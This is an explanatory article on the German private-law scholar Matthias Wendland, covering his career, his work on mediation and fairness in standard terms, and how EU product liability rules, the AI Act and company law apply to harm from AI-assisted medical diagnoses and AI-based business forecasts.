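# Matthias Wendland on AI liability, consumer protection and the EU AI Act

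## Wendland's career and the legal ideas behind the work

Matthias Wendland is a German scholar of private law, which covers contracts, property and compensation between people and companies. He holds the chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation at the University of Oldenburg and, as of September 2026, is also the university's Vice-President for Digitalisation. His work covers fairness in standard terms (contract clauses that one side drafts in advance for many contracts and presents to the other), liability for decisions that people make with AI, the certification of AI systems, and the EU's AI Act. His long books are about procedure and contract. The openly available record of his work on AI is much thinner and consists largely of interviews, university profiles and lecture notices. Searches for it also turn up three other legal scholars with similar names, Christiane Wendehorst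 (a Vienna law professor who writes on AI liability), Domenik Wendt and Janine Wendt.

### From Berlin to Munich

The University of Oldenburg's *Prof Dr Matthias Wendland LL.M. (Harvard)* gives the fullest account of Wendland's career. Wendland studied law at the Humboldt University of Berlin, the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium and the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy in Massachusetts, then took a Master of Laws (LL.M.) at Harvard Law School and worked as a court mediator at the District Court in Quincy, near Boston. The biographical note in the published doctorate, Wendland (2017), *Mediation und Zivilprozess*, adds that Wendland was a visiting researcher at Harvard in 2006–07.

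That stay helps reconcile two descriptions of Wendland's time at Harvard and Fletcher. The University of Oldenburg's *Vice-President for Digitalisation* page lists "academic posts", while the university's other pages list periods of study. Both descriptions fit Harvard, but the other accounts of Fletcher mention only study, which is the safer reading.

Wendland worked for some time in an international commercial law firm before receiving his doctorate from the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich in 2015. The thesis won the law faculty's prize and the doctoral prize of the Munich Law Society. In the preface, Wendland thanks the Munich professor Horst Eidenmüller for the idea of writing it. Wendland also thanks Frank Sander of Harvard, a pioneer of the American movement for settling disputes outside court, for opening up new ways of looking at mediation.

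Wendland completed his habilitation, the second, larger thesis with which scholars in German-speaking countries traditionally qualify for a chair, in 2016, also in Munich. He might not have needed to write one, because according to the preface, both examiners thought his doctoral thesis already met the standard for a habilitation. He chose to write one anyway because his next book, on freedom of contract and fairness in contracts, was raising more basic questions about private law. The habilitation licensed him to teach civil law, civil procedure, private international law, comparative law, legal philosophy and the sociology of law. The University of Oldenburg calls this combination rare and says it equips him for debates on the ethics of AI.

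### Graz in 2021, Oldenburg in 2023

Wendland taught and did research in Heidelberg and Freiburg before taking his first chair, at the University of Graz in Austria, probably in the first months of 2021. In an interview with the university after his first weeks there, he mentions a course in the current summer semester and a symposium in October on theory- and evidence-based policy. The University of Graz's *Schlaue Regeln* dates the symposium to 8 October 2021, which places the interview in the spring or early summer of that year.

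Sources give the Graz post different titles. In the interview it is a professorship for "Law and Business Innovation" linking the law faculty and the faculty of social and economic sciences. The University of Oldenburg's notice *Matthias Wendland appointed* lists it as a chair of Civil Law, Business Law and Information and Data Law. The University of Vienna's announcement of a conference volume uses a third title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence Law". The interview and the Vienna announcement both place Wendland at Graz's institute for corporate and international business law, so the different titles don't suggest more than one post.

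Wendland most likely moved to Oldenburg in 2023. The University of Graz's research profile *Soll Künstliche Intelligenz entscheiden?* (2022) confirms the Graz post in January 2022, and the Vienna announcement, for a volume due out in March 2023, still lists Wendland as a Graz professor. The Oldenburg appointment appears in Einblicke's *Berufungen* (2023), the appointments column in the 2023/24 issue of the university's magazine. No month is on record. Older pages that place Wendland in Graz are still online but out of date.

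The vice-presidency is a new post. The University of Oldenburg reported in *Senate paves the way for new university leadership* that its Senate had voted for Wendland to serve a three-year term from 1 September, subject to approval by the state ministry. The year must be 2026, since a university page dated 7 September 2026 describes him as in office. Wendland told the Senate that AI was central to a digitalisation strategy with four parts: AI expertise in research, teaching and administration; computing and data infrastructure; AI-supported learning and assessment; and modern administrative processes. This is a programme for managing a university, so it is weak evidence of his views on what AI law should require.

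### Mediation, civil procedure and legal philosophy

In mediation, a neutral mediator helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a result, so any settlement needs their agreement. In a civil trial, a judge decides for them with the authority of the state, on the basis of claims that the law recognises. Wendland treats the two as near opposites, since mediation is confidential, informal and cooperative, while a trial is usually public, formal and adversarial. In his doctorate, he examines how a court system that legislators built around the trial can incorporate mediation without damaging either.

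The book runs to 1,093 pages. Early on it lists the built-in limits of a trial, which looks backwards, allows only winning or losing, forces people into the roles of opponents, and replaces their actual conflict with a legal one. The longest chapter, at some 370 pages, sets out principles for matching disputes to procedures. Under these principles, several kinds of procedure should exist side by side, each with its own structure and roles, and the choice between them should depend on what each is for and how well it suits the case. Mediation has priority, and trials are for what mediation can't settle. Wendland anticipates being taken for a sceptic of courts, and the preface describes the book as "a passionate plea for the civil trial", and just as much for mediation.

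The parties to a mediation can agree on something that no court would have ordered, so Wendland turns to legal philosophy for a standard other than the law's own by which such a settlement could be just. His chapter of about 140 pages covers ideas from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas to the Harvard model of negotiation, in which people bargain over their interests instead of their positions. He distinguishes fairness of procedure, exchange and distribution, then spends some forty pages on the golden rule, the principle of treating others as one would want to be treated. The publisher, Mohr Siebeck, uses the connection between mediation and legal philosophy as the selling point in its summary of the book.

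Wendland's work also raises a more general question, which the habilitation addresses for contracts, of whether an agreement deserves legal force because the parties reached it in the proper form or because its content is fair. Wendland's later remarks on AI are also philosophical. In the 2022 profile by the University of Graz, Wendland observes that algorithms increasingly replace human decisions, and objects that legal, economic and political action presupposes human responsibility, autonomy and rationality. This objection concerns the purpose of law, so more accurate algorithms would not answer it.

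Wendland still publishes on the third strand, civil procedure, which is the law of where to sue, who has to prove what, and how the winner collects the money. The University of Oldenburg's *Chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation* page announces his commentary on sections 1067 to 1120 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, in the sixth edition (2025) of Wieczorek/Schütze, a 14-volume work that explains the code section by section for judges and practitioners. Wendland's part takes up more than 120 pages and covers European civil procedure, the rules for disputes that cross borders inside the EU. These rules govern how a court serves documents or takes evidence in another member state, how small claims work, and how a judgment from one member state is enforced in another. For example, a customer in Oldenburg who wins against a seller in Lyon needs a certificate from the German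 court to have the judgment enforced in France.

None of these topics is about AI, but Wendland also asks who has to prove what when he discusses AI. In the Graz interview, he presents the black-box problem, the difficulty of tracing how an AI system reached an output, mainly as an obstacle to proving fault and causation.

### Three kinds of liability

Suppose a hospital runs chest scans through an AI system that marks suspicious areas. On one patient's scan it marks nothing, and the radiologist signs the scan off as clear. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original image. The patient now needs much harsher treatment than she would have a year earlier. Whether anyone owes her compensation depends on which kind of liability applies.

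Under **fault-based liability**, the ordinary rule in German law (section 823 of the Civil Code), the injured person must show that someone caused the harm carelessly or intentionally. The patient could try to show that the radiologist barely looked at the image, or that the hospital used the system on a type of scan the manufacturer had not designed it for. If everyone did what a careful professional would have done, her claim fails, even though the system was wrong. She also has to prove that the carelessness made her worse off. But if she proves a gross error in treatment of a kind that could cause such harm, German courts presume that it did unless the other side proves otherwise.

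**Strict liability** is liability for harm from a source of danger, whether or not anyone was careless. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car generally owes compensation when the car injures someone on the road, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The reasoning is that whoever creates a danger for their own benefit should also bear its cost. If strict liability applied to the scan, the hospital or another operator would pay simply because it had used the system. But in Germany only the legislature can create strict liability, and neither Germany nor the EU has a statute of this kind for diagnostic AI. Even under such a statute, the patient would have to prove causation. The tumour made her ill and the system only failed to detect it, so she would need to show that a correct reading would have led to earlier treatment, and that earlier treatment would have helped.

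**Product liability** is a manufacturer's liability for harm that a defective product causes, without proof of fault. Lawyers often class it as a form of strict liability, but the patient still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One missed tumour doesn't establish that, since good radiologists miss tumours too. She would have a better case if, for example, the system regularly failed on images from a common type of scanner. The claim is against the manufacturer, so it doesn't help her if the system was sound and the hospital used it badly.

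The EU has had common rules on product liability since 1985, but lawyers long argued about whether software was a "product". Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles that it is. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They also ease the burden of proof. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is at least likely.

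### The AI Act and why it does not pay the patient

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour in a way that leads to unjustified treatment) and manipulation that causes serious harm. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside approval under EU safety law. Under the 2024 text, a scan-reading system that needs such approval as a medical device is high-risk for the second reason. Some lower-risk systems carry only transparency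 duties, such as making sure chatbot users can tell that they are dealing with a machine and labelling deepfakes. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties under the Act. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of rules.

The Act sets out what companies and public bodies must do before and during the use of a system, and it leaves enforcement to public authorities. They can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, and more for banned practices, but the money goes to public funds. The patient can complain to the authority, but the Act gives her no claim for damages against the manufacturer or the hospital.

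The two questions also differ because a safety rule concerns whether the provider took the required precautions, while a liability rule determines who bears the loss once something has gone wrong. A manufacturer can meet every requirement and pass the conformity assessment, and its system will still miss some tumours, while gaps in another manufacturer's paperwork may never hurt anyone.

A breach of the Act can still help the patient indirectly, through private law. Under the 2024 directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code provides a second route. Anyone who culpably breaks a law that exists to protect particular people must compensate them for the resulting harm. Lawyers still disagree about which provisions of the AI Act, if any, count as such laws.

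## Fairness in standard terms and digital consumer contracts, from 2016

German courts strike out unfair clauses in contracts between companies if one side put them forward as standard terms, even though companies normally have to keep to the contracts they sign. In *Vertragsfreiheit und Vertragsgerechtigkeit* ("freedom of contract and fairness in contracts"), the published version of his habilitation, Wendland (2019) asks what entitles the courts to do this and whether they go too far.

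The book opens with the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, meaning that someone who consents suffers no injustice. Wendland notes that no ancient author has it in this form. Nineteenth-century lawyers drew the general rule from a passage in which the Roman jurist Ulpian was writing only about insults to a person's honour. Wendland also thinks the maxim is a poor guide to contracts. A signature shows that someone agreed, but not that the terms are fair or that the person had a real choice, and German law already releases people from many contracts because one of these was missing. He concludes that a contract binds only subject to fairness.

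### The dispute over terms between businesses

Suppose a manufacturer sells a bottling machine for 200,000 euros under standard terms that cap its liability at that price. If the machine fails and the buyer loses 500,000 euros in sales, the buyer will ask a court to strike out the cap.

The manufacturer's first defence is that the two companies negotiated the clause, since courts don't review negotiated clauses as standard terms. But the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, accepts this only if the drafter was seriously prepared to change the clause and gave the other side a real chance to influence it. Even if the companies discussed the contract for weeks, courts can still review the clauses they left unchanged. Sections 308 and 309 of the Civil Code list banned clauses. Most of these bans apply directly only to contracts with consumers, but the court treats them as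 an indication of what is unfair between businesses too. The banned clauses include liability caps that extend to gross negligence, so this cap would probably be invalid, and the manufacturer would then be liable without an upper limit.

Wendland reports heavy criticism of this case law. Critics say it treats companies almost like consumers, although section 310 requires courts to take account of commercial customs, and that it drives companies to choose Swiss law for their contracts. He also cites 2014 empirical work by Leuschner, which found that limits on liability in standard terms often fail under the court's standards.

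He nevertheless sides with the court. According to Hellwege's (2021) review of *Vertragsfreiheit und Vertragsgerechtigkeit* in *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, Wendland argues that a business can also be at a disadvantage when it meets standard terms, that the law shouldn't distinguish further between kinds of business, and that the courts already take commercial needs into account. He therefore sees no need for reform. The disadvantage he has in mind doesn't depend on size or wealth, because even a large company can be in a weak position when it faces a text that someone else has had time to prepare for hundreds of contracts.

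This also explains why he rejects the usual economic justification for reviewing standard terms, which is that reading and negotiating the small print costs more than it is worth. That makes sense for a parking ticket, but in a contract worth millions a lawyer's fee is small by comparison, and German courts review those contracts too. Wendland therefore looks for a different justification that covers every case. Hellwege points out that the rules could instead be split and justified separately for different kinds of contract, which Wendland doesn't discuss. Critics of the case law could accept everything Wendland says about consumers and still argue for such a split.

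Wendland also finds support in legislation. When Germany implemented an EU directive on late payment in 2014, it added bans on certain clauses specifically in business contracts to section 308 and set a 15-day limit for checking and accepting goods or services, half the maximum the directive allowed. Wendland reads this as recognition that businesses, especially smaller ones, need protection. The German change is better evidence for payment terms than for liability caps, which the new rules don't cover. The Swiss evidence is mixed. The government's draft for a 2012 reform would have protected business customers on the German model, but the final version covered only consumers.

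### The golden rule as a theory of contract

The theoretical half of the book builds on the work of the German jurist Walter Schmidt-Rimpler. He argued that bargaining tends to produce a fair contract because each side agrees only to what it can accept. Standard terms involve no bargaining, so a court may step in. Wendland adds the golden rule, which he had used in his doctorate to judge settlements in mediation. Each party should look at the deal from the other's side and take the other's interests into account, as in the Harvard model of negotiation. Wendland calls this a reciprocity model based on the purpose of the contract.

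Research may well show that cooperative bargaining leads to more efficient deals, but Hellwege objects that it doesn't follow that the law should make it the standard for a valid contract. Schmidt-Rimpler could argue that the Civil Code itself assumes bargaining between the parties, whereas Wendland points to a few general provisions, such as the one on good faith, which Hellwege doesn't consider enough.

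Wendland compares mature use of the golden rule to the highest stage of moral judgement described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which only 5 per cent of the American adults in his study reached. Hellwege also calculates that if both parties have to reach it, only 0.25 per cent of contracts are fair, and courts would have to review nearly all of them. The calculation is crude, because people can deal fairly without reasoning at that stage, but there is a real problem with how far courts should review contracts. Schmidt-Rimpler wanted to keep courts away from deals that people had actually negotiated. Wendland also wants to limit review, to typical imbalances of power, but if every contract has to be fair, it is hard to see why he should stop there.

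Wendland's defence of the courts still holds despite this criticism, because it doesn't depend on the theory. Hellwege could not connect the two halves of the book and describes them as separate works, and he has only praise for the second, on standard terms. The argument that a business can be at a disadvantage when it receives a finished text is plausible whether or not the golden rule is the basis of contract law.

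### How a court reviews a clause

In *Die Allgemeinen Geschäftsbedingungen*, a Heidelberg lecture, Magnus divides the subject into what counts as a standard term, how it becomes part of the contract and whether its content is fair. In practice, a court also has to interpret the clause and, if it strikes the clause out, deal with the resulting gap.

A clause does not become part of the contract if it is so unusual that the customer had no reason to expect it. An example is a maintenance contract hidden in the terms for buying a coffee machine.

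The court then works out what the clause means to an average customer. If two readings are possible, the court resolves the doubt against the drafter. Courts usually begin with the reading that is worse for the customer, because if the clause is invalid on that reading, it does not bind the customer at all.

Under the general fairness test in section 307, a clause is invalid if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side, contrary to good faith. A clause typically does this if it departs from the basic idea of the statutory rule it replaces, or limits essential rights so much that the contract no longer serves its purpose. A clause can also be invalid because it is unclear. Courts review clauses that let one side change the price later, but not whether the agreed price itself is fair.

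If a clause is invalid, the rest of the contract normally remains in force and the statutory rule replaces the clause. The court won't reduce an excessive clause to the legal maximum, since drafters could then ask for too much without risk. If no statutory rule fits, courts sometimes work out what reasonable parties would have agreed.

Consumers get extra protection at several of these points. According to Kraft (2016), section 310 exempts contracts with business customers from the special rules on how terms become part of the contract and from the lists of banned clauses, except for the two late-payment bans.

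| | Consumer | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Clause drafted for one contract only | Review is possible if the consumer could not influence it | No review as a standard term |
| Getting terms into the contract | The seller must point them out and give a reasonable chance to read them | Ordinary agreement is enough, even tacit |
| Lists of banned clauses | Apply directly | Mostly only an indication of unfairness |
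| Background to the deal | The circumstances in which the consumer signed count | Commercial customs count |

### EU rules for digital products

While Wendland was finishing the habilitation, the EU was changing its plans for contract law. In 2011 the European Commission had proposed a Common European Sales Law, a full set of rules that parties could choose instead of national law. Wendland discusses it in the habilitation because it would have allowed courts to review terms between businesses, in some respects more strictly than German law. That proposal failed, and the Commission explains in a document from the Council of the European Union that in 2015 it instead proposed to fully harmonise selected rules for online sales and digital content, including some content that people pay for with something other than money.

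Wendland wrote about the two proposals in the *Europäische Zeitschrift für Wirtschaftsrecht* in 2016 and used the word "revolutionary" in the article, though we can't tell from that word alone whether he welcomed them. The proposals became two directives in 2019, on digital products and on the sale of goods, and neither contains a general fairness test for terms between businesses. The EU has since adopted a narrower test in the Data Act, under which a business can challenge unfair terms on access to data that another business has imposed on it.

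Germany implemented the directive on digital products in sections 327 and following of the Civil Code. Stierle (2021) describes the draft as a separate contract law for digital products sold to consumers. The rules took effect on 1 January 2022 and, according to Salehian (2022), cover almost everything digital. They apply if the consumer pays money, and often if the consumer provides personal data instead. A product has to match both the contract and what users can normally expect, and the provider must supply updates. If the product falls short, the consumer can demand a fix and, if that fails, a lower price or an end to the contract.

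These rules leave less room for standard terms. A provider who wants to supply less than users normally expect must specifically tell the consumer so before the contract, and the consumer must agree expressly and separately, so a clause in the small print is not enough. Wendland covers the consequences in his commentary on the review of standard terms in *Staudinger*, a large commentary on the Civil Code. The University of Oldenburg names the new law on digital consumer contracts as one focus of his 2025 edition. He also updated the *Staudinger* volume on standard terms in cross-border contracts, which deals with clauses that choose a country's law or courts.

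### A subscription with an algorithmic price

In a hypothetical case, a customer subscribes to a video service for 12 euros a month. The terms let the provider adjust the price at any time, using software that calculates it from costs, demand and viewing habits. After five months the software raises the price to 15 euros. The following analysis applies the Civil Code to this clause and does not report anything Wendland has written about such clauses.

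The clause is a standard term, and it probably became part of the contract if the order page clearly linked to the terms. Subscribers expect prices to change now and then, although a price that depends on their own viewing habits might count as a surprise. The ban on short-notice price increases in section 309 doesn't apply, because it excludes continuing contracts such as subscriptions. But the clause almost certainly fails the general test in section 307, because it sets no limit on increases, doesn't oblige the provider to pass on savings, and leaves customers unable to work out what they might have to pay. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice struck out a non-algorithmic price clause used by the pay-TV company Premiere, partly because subscribers couldn't tell how much weight each cost had.

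Using an algorithm to set prices adds the black-box problem, since even the provider may struggle to say why a price rose. Explainable AI, which shows the factors behind an output, could help explain an increase, but only after it happens. Customers need to be able to see from the clause, when they sign up, what kind of increases to expect.

Without the clause, the price stays at 12 euros, and the customer can reclaim the extra 3 euros a month unless they separately agreed to the increase. But in long-running energy contracts, the Federal Court of Justice doesn't let customers challenge an increase unless they objected within three years of the first bill that included it. Separate rules on digital products apply when the provider changes the service itself. The provider can't charge extra for the change, and the customer can usually cancel if it makes the service noticeably worse.

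On Wendland's view, the clause is open to review because the customer had no part in writing it. His golden rule also supports review, since no provider would sign a contract that let its own suppliers charge whatever their software suggested. His position matters more if the subscriber is a hotel rather than a consumer, because he would let the hotel challenge the clause too, while some of his opponents would hold it to what it signed.

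### Automated decisions about consumers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A refused loan clearly has such an effect, but an extra 3 euros for a video service probably doesn't. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human look at it. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's part in a decision and the main reasons for that decision. It covers only decisions that seriously affect someone to their detriment, in most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit checks, so it depends on the Act's high-risk rules being in force.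 Ordinary consumer pricing isn't on the list, so Article 86 doesn't help the video subscriber. Ebers, in *EU Consumer Law and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, examines whether the Act does enough for consumers, including whether they have remedies of their own. Wendehorst told a Vienna event in October 2024 that the Act has several gaps for consumers, according to the University of Vienna's *AI and Consumer Protection* (2024). None of the works by Wendland named above is about automated decisions of this kind, though he may have written on them elsewhere.

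## Liability for decisions made with AI, from 2021

A right to an explanation can help someone contest a refused loan, but it doesn't compensate anyone for an injury. When Wendland came to Graz in 2021, he made liability for AI, especially in medicine, a main subject of his research. The University of Graz reported that he was also working with bioinformaticians on the medical use of AI systems.

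### The black-box argument

In his interview with the University of Graz, Wendland argues that AI systems, unlike earlier technology, develop their own models, learn by themselves and adapt their behaviour, so nobody can predict or check how they will behave. Because nobody can see how a system reached an output, he says, it becomes "practically impossible" to prove fault or trace cause and effect.

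If an AI system fails to mark a patient's tumour and a radiologist then signs the scan off as clear, the patient would want to know why the system missed it, so that she could show that the manufacturer was careless. But the system derived its own rule for recognising tumours from training images and stored it as a mass of numbers, so there is no rule written by engineers that she could read and criticise. She can't point to the mistake, so she can't easily show that a more careful manufacturer would have avoided it.

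The argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning in the hospital, since a later version may give a different result for the same scan. But manufacturers of medical AI often freeze a system before they sell it. A frozen system will normally give the same output for the same image, so an expert can check its behaviour even though it is still a black box.

### Is proof really impossible?

Logs can show which version of the system read the scan, what it marked and how long the radiologist had the image open, but rarely why the system missed the tumour. Wendland discusses the limits of such records in a chapter of *Smart Regulation* (2023), which he edited with Eisenberger and Niemann and which came out of the 2021 symposium in Graz. He wrote the chapter with Anna Polzer and Stefan Thalmann, a big-data specialist at the university. They argue that a complete record of a system that keeps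 learning would have to include every intermediate version and the raw data behind it, which soon becomes technically and financially unmanageable.

Testing works better because nobody has to look inside the system. An expert can run it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and count the misses for each type of scanner. A much higher count for one common type would give the patient the evidence of a defect that she needs. The chapter mentions a similar problem in skin-cancer systems, which can learn to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. Researchers can discover this by comparing a system's results on photographs with and without rulers.

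The patient's claim against the hospital may not depend on the algorithm. A court-appointed radiologist can look at the original image and say whether a careful colleague would have seen the tumour. The hospital may also have organised the work badly. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025) argues from German law that an enterprise must carefully select, instruct and supervise both its staff and its AI systems, coordinate how they work together, and take all possible and reasonable precautions. People are known to rely too heavily on a system's output. If the hospital halved the time for each scan because the AI had already looked at it, the patient can use rotas and instructions to challenge that decision. And if an employee caused the harm, the employer is presumed careless under section 831 of the German Civil Code unless it proves otherwise.

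It is also hard to say whether earlier treatment would have helped her, but that is a question for cancer specialists, and it would be just as hard if no AI had been involved.

The more serious obstacles are access and money. German law lets the patient see her own medical records, but the manufacturer has the test results, and she may have to pay for technical advice before she knows whether she has a case. The European Commission warns in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that opacity can make proof "difficult or prohibitively expensive", which is more accurate than Wendland's "practically impossible". His phrase may be right about proving why the system missed this particular tumour, but the patient can often win without proving that.

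### Two EU directives and the case for strict liability

In the interview, Wendland notes that the EU was working towards common liability rules for AI, but he does not say what they should contain. In September 2022, the Commission proposed rules that kept fault-based liability and were meant to make fault and causation easier to prove. Courts could have ordered defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, according to the text published by EU Monitor.

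The proposal also included a presumption of causation. McCormick (2022) explains in *New EU liability rules on AI* that the claimant first had to establish a breach of a duty intended to protect against the damage that occurred. If that breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that it did. For example, if the manufacturer had carelessly left images from a common scanner out of the training data, the patient would not have had to show how that omission led to the missed tumour. She would still have had to prove that the miss harmed her.

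The proposal might not have helped her, however, because a radiologist made the final assessment. One of the proposal's recitals says there is no need to cover harm from a human decision in which the AI system only gave information or advice, since such harm can be traced to the human.

The directive never became law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

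The new product liability rules passed as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December 2026", would have excluded that day, and a correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December". Germany's implementing bill was still in parliament in June 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). The older rules still apply to the hospital's system if the manufacturer placed it on the market before the start date.

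Under the new rules, the manufacturer has to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can require the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The presumption for technically complex cases covers causation as well as defects. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

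The directive also requires a court to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product is defective. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. The radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it can't rely on the system being a black box if ordinary testing would have revealed the failure.

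These rules help her much more against the manufacturer than the old ones did, but it isn't yet clear how courts will apply them. In the introduction to *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, Clemens Danda says the contributors broadly agree that the provisions on disclosure and proof create uncertainty. Danda also warns that manufacturers may be able to limit their liability by defining a product's purpose narrowly. For instance, a manufacturer could approve its system only for certain scanners and blame the hospital for using another.

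The European Parliament went further in 2020, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to its *AI liability directive*. Under strict liability, the patient would no longer have to prove fault, but would still have to prove causation, which is the other half of Wendland's argument.

There is also good reason to hesitate over strict liability for diagnosis. A car creates a new danger, whereas a diagnostic system looks for a tumour that is already there, and may find more tumours than a radiologist would alone. If the hospital had to pay for every tumour missed with AI, but only for careless misses without it, it would have a financial reason to switch the system off. Compulsory insurance could soften that effect. In the Commission's consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with such insurance,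 while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission postponed the question to a later review, which was dropped along with the proposal.

According to the University of Vienna's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Vienna law professor Christiane Wendehorst said that the new product liability directive leaves some AI-specific problems unsolved and that the AI Liability Directive was no "game-changer". Wendland's black-box argument supports some change in the law, but he does not choose between easier proof and strict liability in either the interview or the chapter.

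### A merger based on an AI forecast

The product liability directive covers people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data. A company that loses money because its board relied on a bad forecast can't claim under it, but may sue its own directors.

Wendland had such cases in mind when he told the University of Graz in 2021 that AI could create "liability traps" for decision-makers if a forecast later proved wrong. He gave the example of mergers, where billions of euros and many jobs can be at stake. He and Thalmann were working on a system that would give reasons for its recommendations. Their chapter discusses it under the business judgement rule, which protects directors from liability for a decision that turns out badly if they were properly informed and acted in the company's interest. The chapter deals with Austrian law, but Germany has a similar rule in section 93 of its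 Stock Corporation Act.

Suppose the board of a packaging company buys a competitor for 400 million euros because an AI system forecasts savings of 60 million euros a year. The savings turn out to be 10 million. A court would ask whether the directors could reasonably believe that they had adequate information and were acting for the good of the company. It would not hold them liable just because the purchase was a mistake. If they had seen only the figure of 60 million, they would probably have difficulty meeting this test. They would be much less likely to be held liable if they knew what data the system had used, had tested it on earlier mergers and had compared its forecast with an estimate from their accountants.

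In both countries the directors have to prove that they were careful. The black-box problem therefore makes their defence harder, because they have to justify relying on a figure they can't explain. For the patient, it instead makes the claim harder, since she has to prove someone else's carelessness.

Wendland asks whether directors may base decisions on AI forecasts, and whether they might even have to. The business judgement rule does not forbid them to use a forecast as one source among several. Wendland and colleagues ask whether directors must then check it for plausibility, under principles that the Austrian Supreme Court developed in another context. For comparison, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that directors who rely on legal advice must give a qualified, independent adviser all the facts and check the answer for plausibility. Directors can ask a lawyer to explain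 the answer, but they have very little to check when a system produces only a number.

According to the chapter, a duty to use AI could arise if it substantially enlarges the factual basis for a decision and greatly improves the data. For example, if a widely used system would have shown that the competitor's largest customers were about to leave, a board that didn't use it might have lacked adequate information. But the law requires adequate information, not the best available, so such a duty makes sense only for tools with a proven record and a reasonable cost. Lawyers were still discussing such a duty in March 2026, when KPMG Law's *Business Judgement Rule in the use of AI* (2026) raised the questions of how far the rule covers black-box information and whether companies' governing bodies can be obliged to use AI.

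Companies already let forecasting software reorder stock, but deciding on a merger is a core task of the board. Wendland and colleagues leave open how far directors may delegate such tasks to an AI system. Florian Möslein's reply in the same volume adds that company law specifies which body must make a decision and in what form.

### Does an explanation show that a forecast is sound?

Wendland's preferred remedy is explainable AI, which can, for example, highlight the areas of an MRI image that counted most towards a diagnosis. Wendland and colleagues regard explanations as legally indispensable for directors to use AI safely in strategic decisions. Yet they also describe them as mere hints that the decision-maker has to interpret, and say it is completely unclear how to use them to give directors the legal certainty they need.

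A more basic problem is that an explanation can show what influenced the system, but not whether the system was right. It may highlight the correct part of a lung even when the system has misread what is there.

Explanations are more useful for catching bad reasons, like the ruler in the skin-cancer photographs. The chapter describes a system for a drug manufacturer that monitors a sterile filling line with cameras and classifies human interventions by how critical they are. The developers measured its accuracy, and experts then used the explanations to check that its classifications were based on the relevant parts of the images and not on the background. Wendland and colleagues report that this produced enough evidence to use the system in a highly regulated part of drug production.

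That check worked because the experts knew which parts of the image mattered. It is much harder to know in advance which factors will make a merger succeed. If the system attributes most of the 60 million euros to overlapping sales offices, the directors can check whether the offices overlap, but the explanation doesn't show whether closing such offices usually saves that much. To find out, they would need to compare earlier forecasts with the results, and most companies make too few large acquisitions for a reliable comparison. A convincing explanation could do harm if it led them to trust a system with a poor forecasting record.

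### Responsibility and ability

Wendland says in the 2021 article that AI can only prepare decisions and can never replace human rationality, since real people must ultimately take responsibility. In the interview, he says AI looks like a "glass bead game" beside the wonder of the human mind.

Wendland is right that, under the law, a company can't sue its forecasting software and directors remain liable for how they use it. Whether AI makes better decisions than people is a separate, factual question, and newer evidence counts against his view. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports on a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*,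 the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent, against 47 per cent for physicians.

The study used simulated cases, which leave out much of what happens on a ward, and it didn't cover reading scans or forecasting mergers. But the system chose what to ask and which tests to order, and then reached a diagnosis, so it did much more than prepare a decision for someone else.

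A doctor who often overrules a more accurate system may leave the patient worse off, even though the doctor has to answer for the result. It would then make more sense to judge doctors and hospitals by the duties Mayrhofer describes, such as choosing a suitable system and supervising its use, than by whether someone questioned every output. Greater accuracy also makes a duty to use AI more plausible, since a hospital that ignored a clearly better and affordable system might itself be careless.

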